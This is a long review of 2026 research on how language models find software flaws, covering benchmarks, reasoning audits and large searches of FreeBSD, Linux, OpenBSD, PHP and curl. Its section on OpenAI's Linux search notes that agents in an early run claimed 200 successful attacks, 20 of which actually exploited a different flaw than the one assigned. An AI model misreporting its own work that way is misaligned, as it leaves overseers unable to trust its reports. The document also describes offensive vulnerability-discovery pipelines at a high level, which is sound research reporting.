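*SBVUL* (2026) tested four current models on 200 pairs, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored clearly above the 25% that guessing can reach. It judged 84 pairs correctly (42%) at a very high reasoning setting and 78 at a medium one. DeepSeek V4.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 each judged between 47 and 59 pairs correctly (23.5% to 29.5%). Opus flagged both versions in most of the pairs it got wrong, whereas Qwen cleared both versions in 107 pairs. When a detection counted only if the model also identified the right flaw, the range of recall across models fell from 0.42–0.94 to 0.26–0.73.

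### Scoring the reason along with the verdict

Lu and colleagues scored three things together: whether the code was vulnerable, what the model answered, and whether its explanation matched the real cause.

| Code | Model's answer | Explanation matches the cause | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Yes | Flaw found |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | No | Flaw missed |
| Vulnerable | Safe | Not needed | Flaw missed |
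| Patched | Safe | Not needed | Correctly cleared |
| Patched | Vulnerable | No | False alarm |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Yes | Correctly cleared |

The last row covers cases where the model understood the fix but flagged some other concern. The scoring is stricter on vulnerable code than on patched code, where a "safe" answer counts as correct regardless of the explanation.

This method requires a reliable account of what caused each flaw. GPT-5 drafted the accounts from patches, bug reports and developers' discussions. For 100 of the flaws, two of the researchers worked out the cause without seeing the drafts, and they agreed with GPT-5 every time. People also settled 14 cases in which the evidence conflicted. These 114 flaws, each with its patched version, made 228 samples. Ten models, ranging from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights to Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged every sample twice,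 once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that named the weakness category. GPT-5 then compared each of the 4,560 explanations with the reference account. The researchers checked 400 of these judgements by hand and found that 9% of the "mismatch" rulings and 1.5% of the "match" rulings were wrong.

Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong reason. The share was 34.6% with the plain prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the weakness. Correcting for the judge's error rates would lower the overall figure only to about 29%.

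The models gave the right verdict in 2,394 of 4,560 cases (52.5%), barely better than guessing on these pairs, and guesses that turn out right will often come with bad explanations. The 30% therefore comes from models that mostly couldn't do the task, and a much more accurate detector would probably have a lower figure. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 with the plain prompt flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%.

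Lu and colleagues also measured how often a model reasoned correctly about both halves of a pair. Even Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did so less than 30% of the time. That figure appears to be a share of all pairs. If so, it doesn't support their conclusion that a model that identifies a flaw fails to understand the fix in more than 70% of cases, because many of the remaining pairs would be ones where the model never identified the flaw.

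The most direct evidence on unfamiliar code comes from a separate experiment on 100 short programs from the Juliet suite of artificial tests. The researchers renamed variables, inserted code that never runs and made other changes that left the flaws intact. With the plain prompt, the average F1 for correct reasoning fell by 27 points, from 53% to 27%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 69% to 23%. When the prompt named the weakness, the average loss was 14.5 points, and Gemini fell only from 96% to 80%. The good explanations therefore depended on how the code looked. Some of the loss may come from models no longer recognising programs they had seen in training, because Juliet has been public for years.

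The researchers sorted the wrong explanations into 12 types. Invented variables and functions were less common than either misreading what the code does or ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as a check that already prevents the attack. One mistake often led to another, for example when a model misread a branch and then based an attack on that misreading.

Access to the rest of the program seems to help. In a small exploratory test, the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex reached F1 scores of 78% and 81% for correct reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without tools scored between 70% and 75%, depending on the prompting method, apparently on the same 114 samples. These differences are small for so few samples, but they are consistent with the large gains from tools on CodeQL alarms.

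### Checking an explanation against the code

A team scanning its own code has no reference explanation to compare with the model's. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) presents VERA, an auditing system that checks the model's explanation against the code instead.

In one paper's introductory example, a model correctly reported a use-after-free but put it at the wrong line because it relied on an outdated comment. The code is a function that removes an entry from a cache. It calls `cache_remove`, which only deletes the entry from an index, but the comment beside the call suggests that it removes the entry itself. The actual error is a few lines later, where the function frees the entry and then reads the entry's name for a log message.

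VERA has the model fill in a structured record instead of writing free prose. The record lists the relevant variables and memory operations, then how each block of memory changes state along each route through the function, then which weaknesses this implies, and finally the verdict. A block can be unallocated, allocated or freed. Freeing a freed block again is a double free, and losing the last pointer to an allocated block is a memory leak. The audit looks for eight types of error:

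| Error | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Scope | The record omits or invents a variable or memory operation |
| Outside assumption | The model treats a guess about other code as a fact |
| State change | Memory becomes "freed" or "allocated" at the wrong point |
| Alias | The model loses track of two pointers to the same memory |
| Gap in the trace | The record skips a relevant step, such as a free |
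| Invented path | The described route through the code does not exist |
| Dead code | The argument relies on lines that never run |
| Contradictory verdict | The conclusion conflicts with the model's own steps |

Ordinary software does most of the checking. Language models check for outside assumptions and aliases, but these two checks were too unreliable for Hu and colleagues to use in their main results.

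Such errors are hard to catch in free prose. When a language model judged ordinary written explanations as a whole, it found no error in 87% of the cases where VERA had found one. In one of those cases, the structured record showed a pointer being set to null and used in the next step, but still listed the function as having no null-pointer problem. Lu and colleagues' judge had an easier job because it had the right answer to compare with.

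The researchers tested six models on 851 pairs of C and C++ functions covering five weaknesses: use-after-free, double free, null-pointer dereference, memory leaks and unreleased resources. Reasoning errors were about as common when the verdict was right as when it was wrong. State-change errors appeared in 39% of the records in each group, and contradictory verdicts appeared in 64% of the records with right answers and 59% of those with wrong ones.

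Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. But the audit also fails a record for omitting a pointer unrelated to the flaw, so some of these errors may not affect the verdict. The team tested VERA by planting errors in records, and several of its checks caught all of them. This shows that the checks detect the errors they are designed for, but not how often the errors they detect in real answers matter.

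Other results are stronger evidence of pattern matching. All six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, but only 37 real flaws were missed by all six. In about a third of the pairs, a model made exactly the same errors on the vulnerable and patched versions. Similarly, the detectors in Huang and colleagues' Semantic Trap study flagged both versions. Missing context explains some of the false alarms. For unreleased resources, the models flagged 75% of the real leaks and 73% of the safe functions. Code outside the excerpt may release a resource, but the models tended to treat such resources as never released.

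Hu and colleagues also collected flaws disclosed after the models' training and found no significant difference in reasoning errors between these and older flaws. They conclude that contamination alone can't explain the bad reasoning. This agrees with CWE-Trace, where models did about equally badly on older and newer kernel flaws. The paper gives the result in a sentence, without figures. Since errors were also common on the older flaws, the result suggests that exposure to public flaws had not taught these models to explain them. It doesn't show whether a model that reasons well on familiar flaws would also reason well on new ones.

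The newest models in the paper were not much better. Before building VERA, the team had two security experts read free-form answers from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 on 64 use-after-free pairs. The models' accuracy was 46% to 60%, and they named the correct type of weakness for only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. All the models worked from excerpts, without tools.

### Eight small models and one FreeBSD flaw

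In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations, and showcased CVE-2026-4747 as one of the model's finds. Stanislav Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which finds software flaws with other models and so has a commercial interest in showing that Mythos isn't essential. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports giving the vulnerable function to eight smaller or cheaper models. The prompt explained that the function handled credentials from the network and that the length came from the sender. All eight models, including an OpenAI open model that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time, found the overflow with a single request and no tools.

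Most of their explanations were also good. Seven calculated that 96 bytes remained in the buffer. DeepSeek R1 gave 88, which Fort calls arguably the most precise answer. But the code writes eight four-byte fields before the copy, and Johnston's patch sets the limit at 96, so 88 is wrong. Even an expert can easily miss a wrong detail in an otherwise correct explanation.

After publication, a reader pointed out that one of these models also reported a vulnerability in the patched function. Fort then ran six of the models three times each on the unpatched and patched code. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the unpatched code but judged the patched code safe in only six of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Across the six models, recall was 100% and pair accuracy, matching the runs one to one, was 33%.

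The false alarms mostly rested on the argument that a negative length could pass the new test. That type of bug is real and worth suspecting in many C programs, but the models made the argument without knowing how FreeBSD declares the length. Fort notes that the argument would fail even if the length were signed, because C converts the value to an unsigned number for this comparison, so −1 becomes about 4.3 billion and the test rejects it.

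Another of Fort's tests used safe code that looks dangerous. A short Java program puts a user's input in a list between two fixed words, deletes the first word and then uses the second remaining item in a database query. That item is a fixed word, so the input never reaches the query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost track of the list and reported an SQL injection, while DeepSeek R1 got it right in four out of four attempts. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 also passed. A model's size was a poor predictor of whether it traced the data or matched a familiar pattern.

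### A chosen function and a whole codebase

Critics objected that Fort had done the hard part by choosing the function, since a model searching an operating system would have to find it among millions of lines of code without raising too many false alarms. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on how well the models would do in an unaided search, but argues that a well-built system would narrow down the code before asking a model to judge it.

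Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products, measured part of this gap in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) by running five models eight times each on the same FreeBSD flaw. Given the whole file, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two of eight runs, and the other four models never did. Given the function alone, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the flaw in all eight. Vidoc Security, another security company, got better results from whole files. In its *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, so the set-up matters as well as the amount of code.

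Semgrep's results also depend on how it graded explanations. It gave partial credit to answers that blamed the way the code rounds lengths up, although the patch fixes a missing limit on the length. Some of the successes on the single function may therefore be correct verdicts with doubtful explanations.

AISLE responded by building a scanner that examines every file. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes how a cheap model first writes a briefing on a file, a second request looks for flaws, and several more rounds check whether each finding can be rejected, using a text search of the whole codebase. On the file containing CVE-2026-4747, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the patched file in one of 18. Compared with the single-function test, the extra rounds removed most of the false alarms about this flaw but also caused some missed detections. The count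 excludes false alarms about anything else in the file, and Fort had tuned the prompts for memory errors in C, the type of flaw being sought.

Fort then ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings passed the checks, and his team reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest scores. Some were real bugs, and at the time of the post a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed one of them. The post shows that cheap models can find new bugs, but Fort gives no overall precision, so it is unclear how much checking each bug takes. He also expects the scanner to miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

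The security blogger clearbluejar, who teaches a paid course on such tools, independently tested AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files in *System Over Model, Tested*. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings survived, and the blogger checked all of them against the source code. One was a real defect, unrelated to CVE-2026-4747. The model had examined the function containing that vulnerability, but its output stated that the code limited the copy to 96 bytes, a limit that only the patch adds.

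That failure was unusual. Gemma found the overflow in all 17 repeat scans of the file. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which had dropped the flaw when its three checking rounds disagreed, retained it in 11 of 14 repeats. A single run is therefore weak evidence of what a model can or can't explain.

The false alarms were more persistent, so clearbluejar added a step in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point where an attacker could supply the data. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to five. When clearbluejar gave the model the correct report of CVE-2026-4747 at this step, the model kept it in all five runs.

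## Can language models find flaws that nobody had recorded?

Fort, Semgrep and clearbluejar all knew which FreeBSD flaw they hoped a model would find. When researchers look for flaws that nobody has recorded, they have no list of right answers to check the results against, but a model can't succeed by remembering an advisory. Several companies and researchers ran such searches on widely used software in 2025 and 2026, and in some cases the software's maintainers judged the results.

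In one early success, security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find an unrecorded flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes using only the o3 API, with no tools or agent. Heelan had been auditing ksmbd and first tested o3 on flaws from that audit. For one flaw in the login code, o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*. Heelan then gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands, about 12,000 lines, and o3 reported the new flaw, a use-after-free in the code that logs a user off. Heelan confirmed it and the kernel developers patched it.

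### Anthropic's search with Mythos Preview

Anthropic did the same thing on a much larger scale in the weeks before it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they searched for new flaws because the model had nearly reached the top score on their existing benchmarks, and because a good score on known flaws may only show that it remembers them.

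They used a more elaborate version of Carlini's earlier script. Mythos Preview first rated every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file of constants would get a 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet would get a 5. The agents then started on the highest-rated files. Each agent had the source code and a working copy of the program but no internet connection, so it couldn't look anything up. It read the code and ran the program to test any bug it suspected. It then either reported a bug, with a demonstration, or concluded that there was none. The final check of each report also removed flaws that were real but trivial.

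The oldest flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Since 1998 its network code has kept a list of gaps in the data that another computer has acknowledged receiving. The code checked one end of each acknowledged range but not the other. That omission is harmless by itself, but combined with a mistake in how the code compares very large numbers, it lets a stranger crash the machine. The researchers spent under $20,000 on about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

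The model found a vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for many large services. The underlying mistake dated from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. The code used a particular number to mark a part of the picture as unowned, but a counter elsewhere could reach the same number. Automated testers had fed FFmpeg millions of random video files over the years without triggering the flaw, because ordinary videos don't push the counter that high. The flaw isn't very dangerous, and the researchers doubt that anyone could build a working attack on it. It is still good evidence that language models can find unrecorded flaws, since the error only shows up when someone compares how two pieces of code use the same number.

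The researchers looked mainly for memory errors, partly because those are easy to check. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program when it touches memory it shouldn't, so a demonstration that triggers the tool confirms the error. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that the model also found ways around login checks and weaknesses in cryptography libraries. A crash detector can't confirm most of these flaws, so the perfect record on memory errors may not extend to them.

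Carlini and colleagues report thousands more flaws that they rate as high or critical in severity. Professional contractors reviewed 198 of the reports by hand, matching the model's severity rating exactly in 89% of cases and coming within one level of it in 98%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that most of the remaining ratings will hold up, but it had sent the contractors the findings it considered most severe, so the 198 aren't a random sample. The percentages also measure agreement about severity, not the share of all the model's suspicions that were right.

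Outsiders could check little of this in April, since maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. For some of the others, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports, which will later prove that the reports existed at the time but not that they are correct.

### Nearly a thousand flaws in Linux

OpenAI published the results of a larger search in November 2026. Its security team had run an unreleased model on the latest Linux kernel in mid-October, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* gives the counts at each stage.

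| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach | About 7% of the kernel |
| Search that code for possible flaws | 2,308 candidates in 12 hours |
| Try to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced (74.7%) in 30 hours |
| Try to turn the most promising into attacks on a standard system | 1,169 attacks that gave full control, 291 that leaked information |
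| Group the full-control attacks by underlying flaw | 948 distinct flaws |

The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. All 948 flaws let someone with an ordinary account take over the machine, and the system wrote a patch for each. OpenAI's researchers reviewed every attack, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

The third row is the most informative about accuracy, because a reproduced flaw has made the kernel misbehave and no longer depends on the model's opinion. The agents failed to reproduce 584 candidates. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI attributes only 3% of those to wrong analysis by the model, which would be about 18. The rest are harder to classify. A flaw may appear only on particular hardware or with very exact timing, so failing to trigger it doesn't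 prove that the code is sound.

Running the code didn't catch every mistake. In an early run the agents claimed 200 successful attacks, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had gained control through an unrecorded flaw other than the one assigned. Checking only whether the agent had taken over the machine would not have caught these 20. OpenAI tightened its instructions and added an independent check that each attack uses the intended flaw.

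When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, the kernel's developers had already patched 61 of the flaws and had patches waiting for another 43. A further 299 were being reported and discussed in public, and the three groups together made up 43% of the total. This is some outside confirmation of the findings, since the developers evidently took these flaws seriously, but it also shows that other people were finding some of the same ones. According to a chart shared by kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman and reported by TechSpot (2026), kernel releases from 6.9 to 6.19 each fixed around 500 flaws with CVE numbers, and the number per release is now close to 2,000. The kernel team's generous policy on CVE numbers can't explain the jump, because it already covered the earlier releases. TechSpot links the rise to AI tools from several developers, including the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

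The search also bears on the objection that Ptacek found most serious, that models may be unable to work out techniques nobody has published. OpenAI's researchers studied a sample of 166 attacks and found ten techniques they had never seen. Outside specialists in attacking the kernel didn't know them either. This is the best evidence so far that a model can work out techniques that people haven't written down. OpenAI has kept the details private for safety reasons, so other researchers can't yet judge whether the ten are new ideas or new combinations of old ones. Specialists also can't rule out that someone already uses one of the techniques in secret, though a secret technique wouldn't have been in the training data.

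### PHP: a weakness that people half knew about

The most publicised find of the year is a less clear-cut test. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) describes both as errors in how PHP cleans up after a request. In one, PHP runs out of memory while setting up its internal data, and the clean-up code may treat the unfinished data as valid. In the other, PHP keeps internal data after freeing the memory behind it, and a later request may use that data. Either flaw could let a stranger run code on a web server without a password.

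Calif, a security company, began auditing PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July at the PHP Foundation's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. It had a method of attack by 1 August (Infobae, *Una inteligencia artificial encontró en dos días cómo explotar una falla*, 2026). Calif reported it on 11 August, and OpenAI's researchers independently traced the same cause that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another route of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September. These dates come from @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない*. The flaws are well confirmed, since PHP's developers accepted them and made major changes to the language's engine to remove them.

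But the underlying weakness had been known, at least in outline, since July 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser first warned of it. The PHP developers partly fixed a related problem in 2020, and in 2024 a developer working for the PHP Foundation noticed signs of what became the first of the two flaws. Cyprus Mail's *Websites down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that the problem was "theorized, but no concrete vectors were found". Nobody had shown that an attacker could use it, the possible fixes risked breaking existing programs, and the developers couldn't agree on one.

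People had already seen the PHP weakness but had failed to show that it was dangerous, because doing so meant trying a great many combinations by hand. Language models helped them show it. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, therefore overstates the discovery a little in writing that it proves AI can uncover critical flaws that people missed for decades. Human guidance also mattered. Daniel Card, a security consultant, says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that "a human decided where to look", starting from the 2004 bug. Ryan Austin, one of the Calif researchers, has cautioned that no model finds every bug with simple prompts, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

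The PHP case also weakens an argument that Carlini and colleagues make for their method. They write that when a model finds an unknown flaw, the discovery must be genuine because the flaw can't have appeared in its training data. A flaw without a CVE number may still have left traces in an old mailing list or a half-finished bug report, as the PHP flaw did. Such traces are unlikely to explain hundreds of finds in Linux, but they might explain a few of the very old ones.

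Maintainers receive many unhelpful reports alongside the useful ones. PHP's security team has published 15 CVEs since July 2026, and in that time has also handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. OpenAI set up the programme behind Calif's audit partly because of this problem, and promises in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that security engineers will review findings before maintainers see them.

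### What the maintainers of curl concluded

Most of the evidence so far comes from companies that sell the models. The best independent evidence comes from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published what happened to the reports his project received. curl has about 176,000 lines of code, which its developers have checked for years with all kinds of automatic tools. In the eight to ten months before Mythos Preview scanned the code, other AI tools, mainly from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, had led to 200 to 300 fixes.

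Someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl for the project, which received the report on 6 May 2026. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the security team reviewed the list for some hours and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and few of those were false. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing, but also wrote that AI tools in general are far better at finding flaws than older code analysers.

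The agents in Anthropic's own searches ran the programs, whereas the scan's notes describe agents that read the files and then rechecked each finding against the source code. In the scan, "confirmed" therefore meant that the model had read the code twice.

A second report, from a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, reached curl in November. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the verdict on each finding.

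| | Mythos Preview, May | Anthropic's scanning service, November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed, all of low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Rejected | 3 | 4 |

In the November results, the scanner pointed to a real defect in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but the maintainers considered only 5 of the 45 (11%) to be vulnerabilities. One finding got the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg's other posts are consistent with these results. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, reports that invented flaws have practically disappeared since spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI. A slide in Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes AI as "still weak at understanding security context".

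Contractors agreed with Mythos Preview's severity ratings 89% of the time, but they reviewed a different set of findings from curl's maintainers. The contractors saw findings from many projects that Anthropic had picked as severe, while curl's maintainers saw everything the scanner had found in one heavily checked program. Curl's maintainers also apply their own standard. They recently raised the requirements for a low-severity vulnerability and now class more far-fetched problems as plain bugs. The Linux kernel team does nearly the opposite and gives a CVE number to almost any bug fix. The same defect can therefore be a vulnerability in one project and a bug in the other, and a model can't tell which from the code alone. This is the shift in P(y | x) described at the start, and it affects findings in familiar code as much as those elsewhere.

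curl also gives a rough idea of how much a single scan misses. By 22 May, about two weeks after the Mythos report, the project had already fixed eleven confirmed vulnerabilities for its next release, including the oldest ever found in curl. Stenberg said that people had found them with other AI tools and none with Mythos, according to Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden*. Some of the eleven may have been fixed before the scan, but probably not all, so Mythos Preview seems to have overlooked several flaws that other tools could find. They haven't run out since. Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026 mentions about ten new reports a day and thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication.

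### Familiar code with an unrecorded flaw

Language models have found flaws in Linux and OpenBSD that nobody had written about, which refutes the argument critics have sometimes made that models can only repeat recorded flaws. Even excluding every flaw that might have left some earlier trace, hundreds remain that a model found, a machine reproduced, and a maintainer or security engineer examined.

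The refutation covers only new instances of familiar kinds of mistake. Stenberg has not yet seen an AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability in curl, only new cases of known errors. The flaws described above fit that pattern. Heelan's was a use-after-free, FFmpeg's was a clash between two meanings of one number, and OpenBSD's combined a missing check with a faulty comparison. OpenAI's ten techniques are new ways of attacking a flaw, so they don't contradict Stenberg. The flaws above also support CSET's argument that most new flaws are variants of known patterns.

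The searches were also easier than they might look because the code was familiar. Linux, OpenBSD, FFmpeg, PHP and curl have been public for decades, so the training data probably includes many versions of their source code, along with manuals, developers' arguments and explanations of earlier bugs. Stenberg's list of what AI tools do well shows how much this background can matter, since it includes spotting code that misuses outside libraries or breaks the published rules of the protocols that curl implements. A model has no such background for a bank's internal library.

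Models now do well at finding unrecorded flaws in familiar code, but these searches barely test them on unfamiliar code. Carlini and colleagues' exploratory work on closed-source software comes closer, but a widely sold product still has public documentation and a known history that a firm's in-house system lacks. In less encouraging tests on unfamiliar code, models lost about 20 points of F1 on Teamscale's private code, and agents succeeded about half as often after Yang and colleagues disguised the software. Both studies used older or weaker models than the autumn searches did, and neither used a search on the scale of OpenAI's, so they don't show how large the gap would be today.

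None of these searches gives a rate of misses, either, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. Anthropic's agents could conclude that a file had no bug, but readers can't tell how often that was true. In June 2026 OpenAI announced a 23-year-old use-after-free in OpenBSD's kernel and 34 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, according to The Hacker News (2026). If the OpenBSD flaw wasn't among the several dozen that Anthropic had found there, a thousand runs of a very strong model had missed it.

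One could estimate how many flaws a search misses by comparing it with a separate search of the same code. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are the same. The first search found 12 of the second's 30, or 40%, which suggests that its 40 flaws are about 40% of a total near 100. This estimate is only sound if the two searches are independent, and searches by language models probably aren't. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that Willy Tarreau, who maintains the network program HAProxy, has seen people with the same widely available tools report the same flaw on successive days. When two searches favour the same easy flaws, their overlap is large and the estimated total is too low. The estimate also leaves out flaws that no current model can find.

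### Why near-chance scores and hundreds of finds can both be right

Models found hundreds of flaws in Linux in the same year that the models Zibaeirad and Vieira tested did no better than guessing on pairs of Linux functions. These results conflict less than they appear to because a search and a benchmark have different requirements.

A model that scores badly on a benchmark of vulnerable–patched pairs can still be useful in a search, because the benchmark requires a correct verdict on every function, including the safe ones, while a search needs only one good run. On Heelan's known flaw, o3 succeeded in only 8 of 100 runs, but that is enough for someone hunting the flaw if the successes can be told apart from the wrong answers with little effort. A search can also skip difficult cases. OpenAI's agents set aside about 93% of the kernel before they started, and any flaw they couldn't work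 out never became a candidate, whereas a benchmark would count it as an error.

Running the code probably makes the largest difference to the quality of the final list. A model that reports a flaw in both the vulnerable and the patched version of every pair scores 50%. If it can run the code, its demonstration will crash the vulnerable version but not the patched one, so only the correct report survives, even though the model is no better at judging code. The small models that flagged the FreeBSD function both before and after its patch had no such check. The two reports on curl are consistent with this. Maintainers rejected three of the five findings in the May report, which came from reading alone, and four of the 45 in the November report, where many findings came with code to reproduce the problem. The scanning service may also have used different models for the two reports, so the comparison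 is suggestive at best.

Running code helps less in judging whether a defect matters. Of the 41 real defects in the November report, 36 were plain bugs, and Stenberg writes that they were mostly problems no user had ever run into.

Newer models have also done much better on the same test. Anthropic regularly runs its models once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and grades the worst crash on five levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the lowest level 150 to 175 times, the second about 100 times and the third once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and a handful at the next two, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs. OpenAI's earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, produced 24 attacks that gave full control of Linux, while its successor found 948 flaws, though the two searches may have differed in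 more than the model used.

A stronger model is not enough by itself. Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer than any model in Zibaeirad and Vieira's test, still judged only 42% of pairs correctly in SBVUL. Tools weren't essential in every case, since o3 found its Linux flaw by reading code, but a specialist had chosen the 12,000 lines it searched and also checked its output. In the larger searches, software did most of the choosing and checking, and people reviewed what was left.

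## Which kinds of unfamiliar code still cause the most trouble?

Most flaws that models found in the large searches of 2026 were in source code that had been public for decades. Other software can differ much more from the training data. Its source code may be unavailable, its language may be rare, it may look unlike anything a person would write, or its safety may depend on rules known only within the company that makes it. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these differences far better than others.

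### Programs without source code

Customers usually receive commercial software as a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Compiling discards comments, most names and much of the structure, so a variable called `credential_length` may survive only as a position in memory. A decompiler tries to rebuild something like the source code, and the result behaves much like the original but doesn't resemble the code that people write and publish. *VulDec* (2026), which presents a detector for binaries, notes that existing detectors tend to do worse on decompiled code or fail altogether. Fine-tuning is also difficult because the collections that pair source code with binaries have no security labels, and most labelled datasets have no binaries.

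The security company Forescout published a study of both forms of code on 12 November 2026. It examined ten TCP/IP stacks, the components that let devices communicate over a network. Manufacturers use the affected software in industrial equipment, medical devices and building controls. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes how Forescout's system worked. Code scanners first flagged suspicious patterns, using 32 rules that the team had written with the help of records from earlier investigations. Agents running on Claude models then examined whether an attacker could reach and exploit the suspect code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, with researchers guiding it where needed.

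| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Initial findings | 362 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 312 |
| Confirmed by testing and review | 99 |
| Of those, previously unknown | 66 (52% of them of high or critical severity) |
| Of those, already known | 33, out of 82 known flaws used for comparison |

About a third of the 312 candidates were real. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the checking about 80. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports the researchers' estimate that the same work would have taken nine months without AI. That comparison overstates the time saved, because the nine months come from an earlier project that had already covered seven of the ten stacks, and the 90 hours leave out the time spent building the system. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours*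 gives a cost of $2.58 per finding, but that figure is the $935 bill for code inspection divided by all 362 initial findings. Total model costs were between $1,200 and $2,300, or $12 to $23 for each confirmed flaw, before paying the experts.

The large searches of Linux and OpenBSD did not show what share of flaws they missed, so Forescout's test on known flaws is valuable evidence. Its system rediscovered 33 of 82 (40%) and missed 49. The test was probably easy, because Claude may well have trained on descriptions of many of these flaws. *Project Memoria*, Forescout's summary of the earlier investigation, counts 97 vulnerabilities and 81 public advisories. The records behind the scanning rules also came from the company's earlier work.

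Inspecting the compiled targets cost about six times as much as inspecting source code and took about twice as long. Errors in the rebuilt code also caused false alarms. The cost and time figures don't measure how many more flaws the system missed in the compiled targets.

A test on Windows comes closer to measuring that loss. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 Windows kernel components without source code or any hint of where to look. Each agent had a disassembler, a debugger and an isolated copy of Windows. A bug counted only if the agent's demonstration crashed a fresh copy of Windows and a language model judged that the crash matched the agent's explanation.

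Seven models found bugs in all 12 components. Of the defects they found, 146 distinct ones still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later, so Microsoft had apparently not fixed them. At most 27 of 248 findings (11%) could have come from a fix that was public before the model's release or cutoff. Some of the defects may only let an attacker crash the machine, but the result shows that models can find unrecorded flaws in programs whose source code they can't read.

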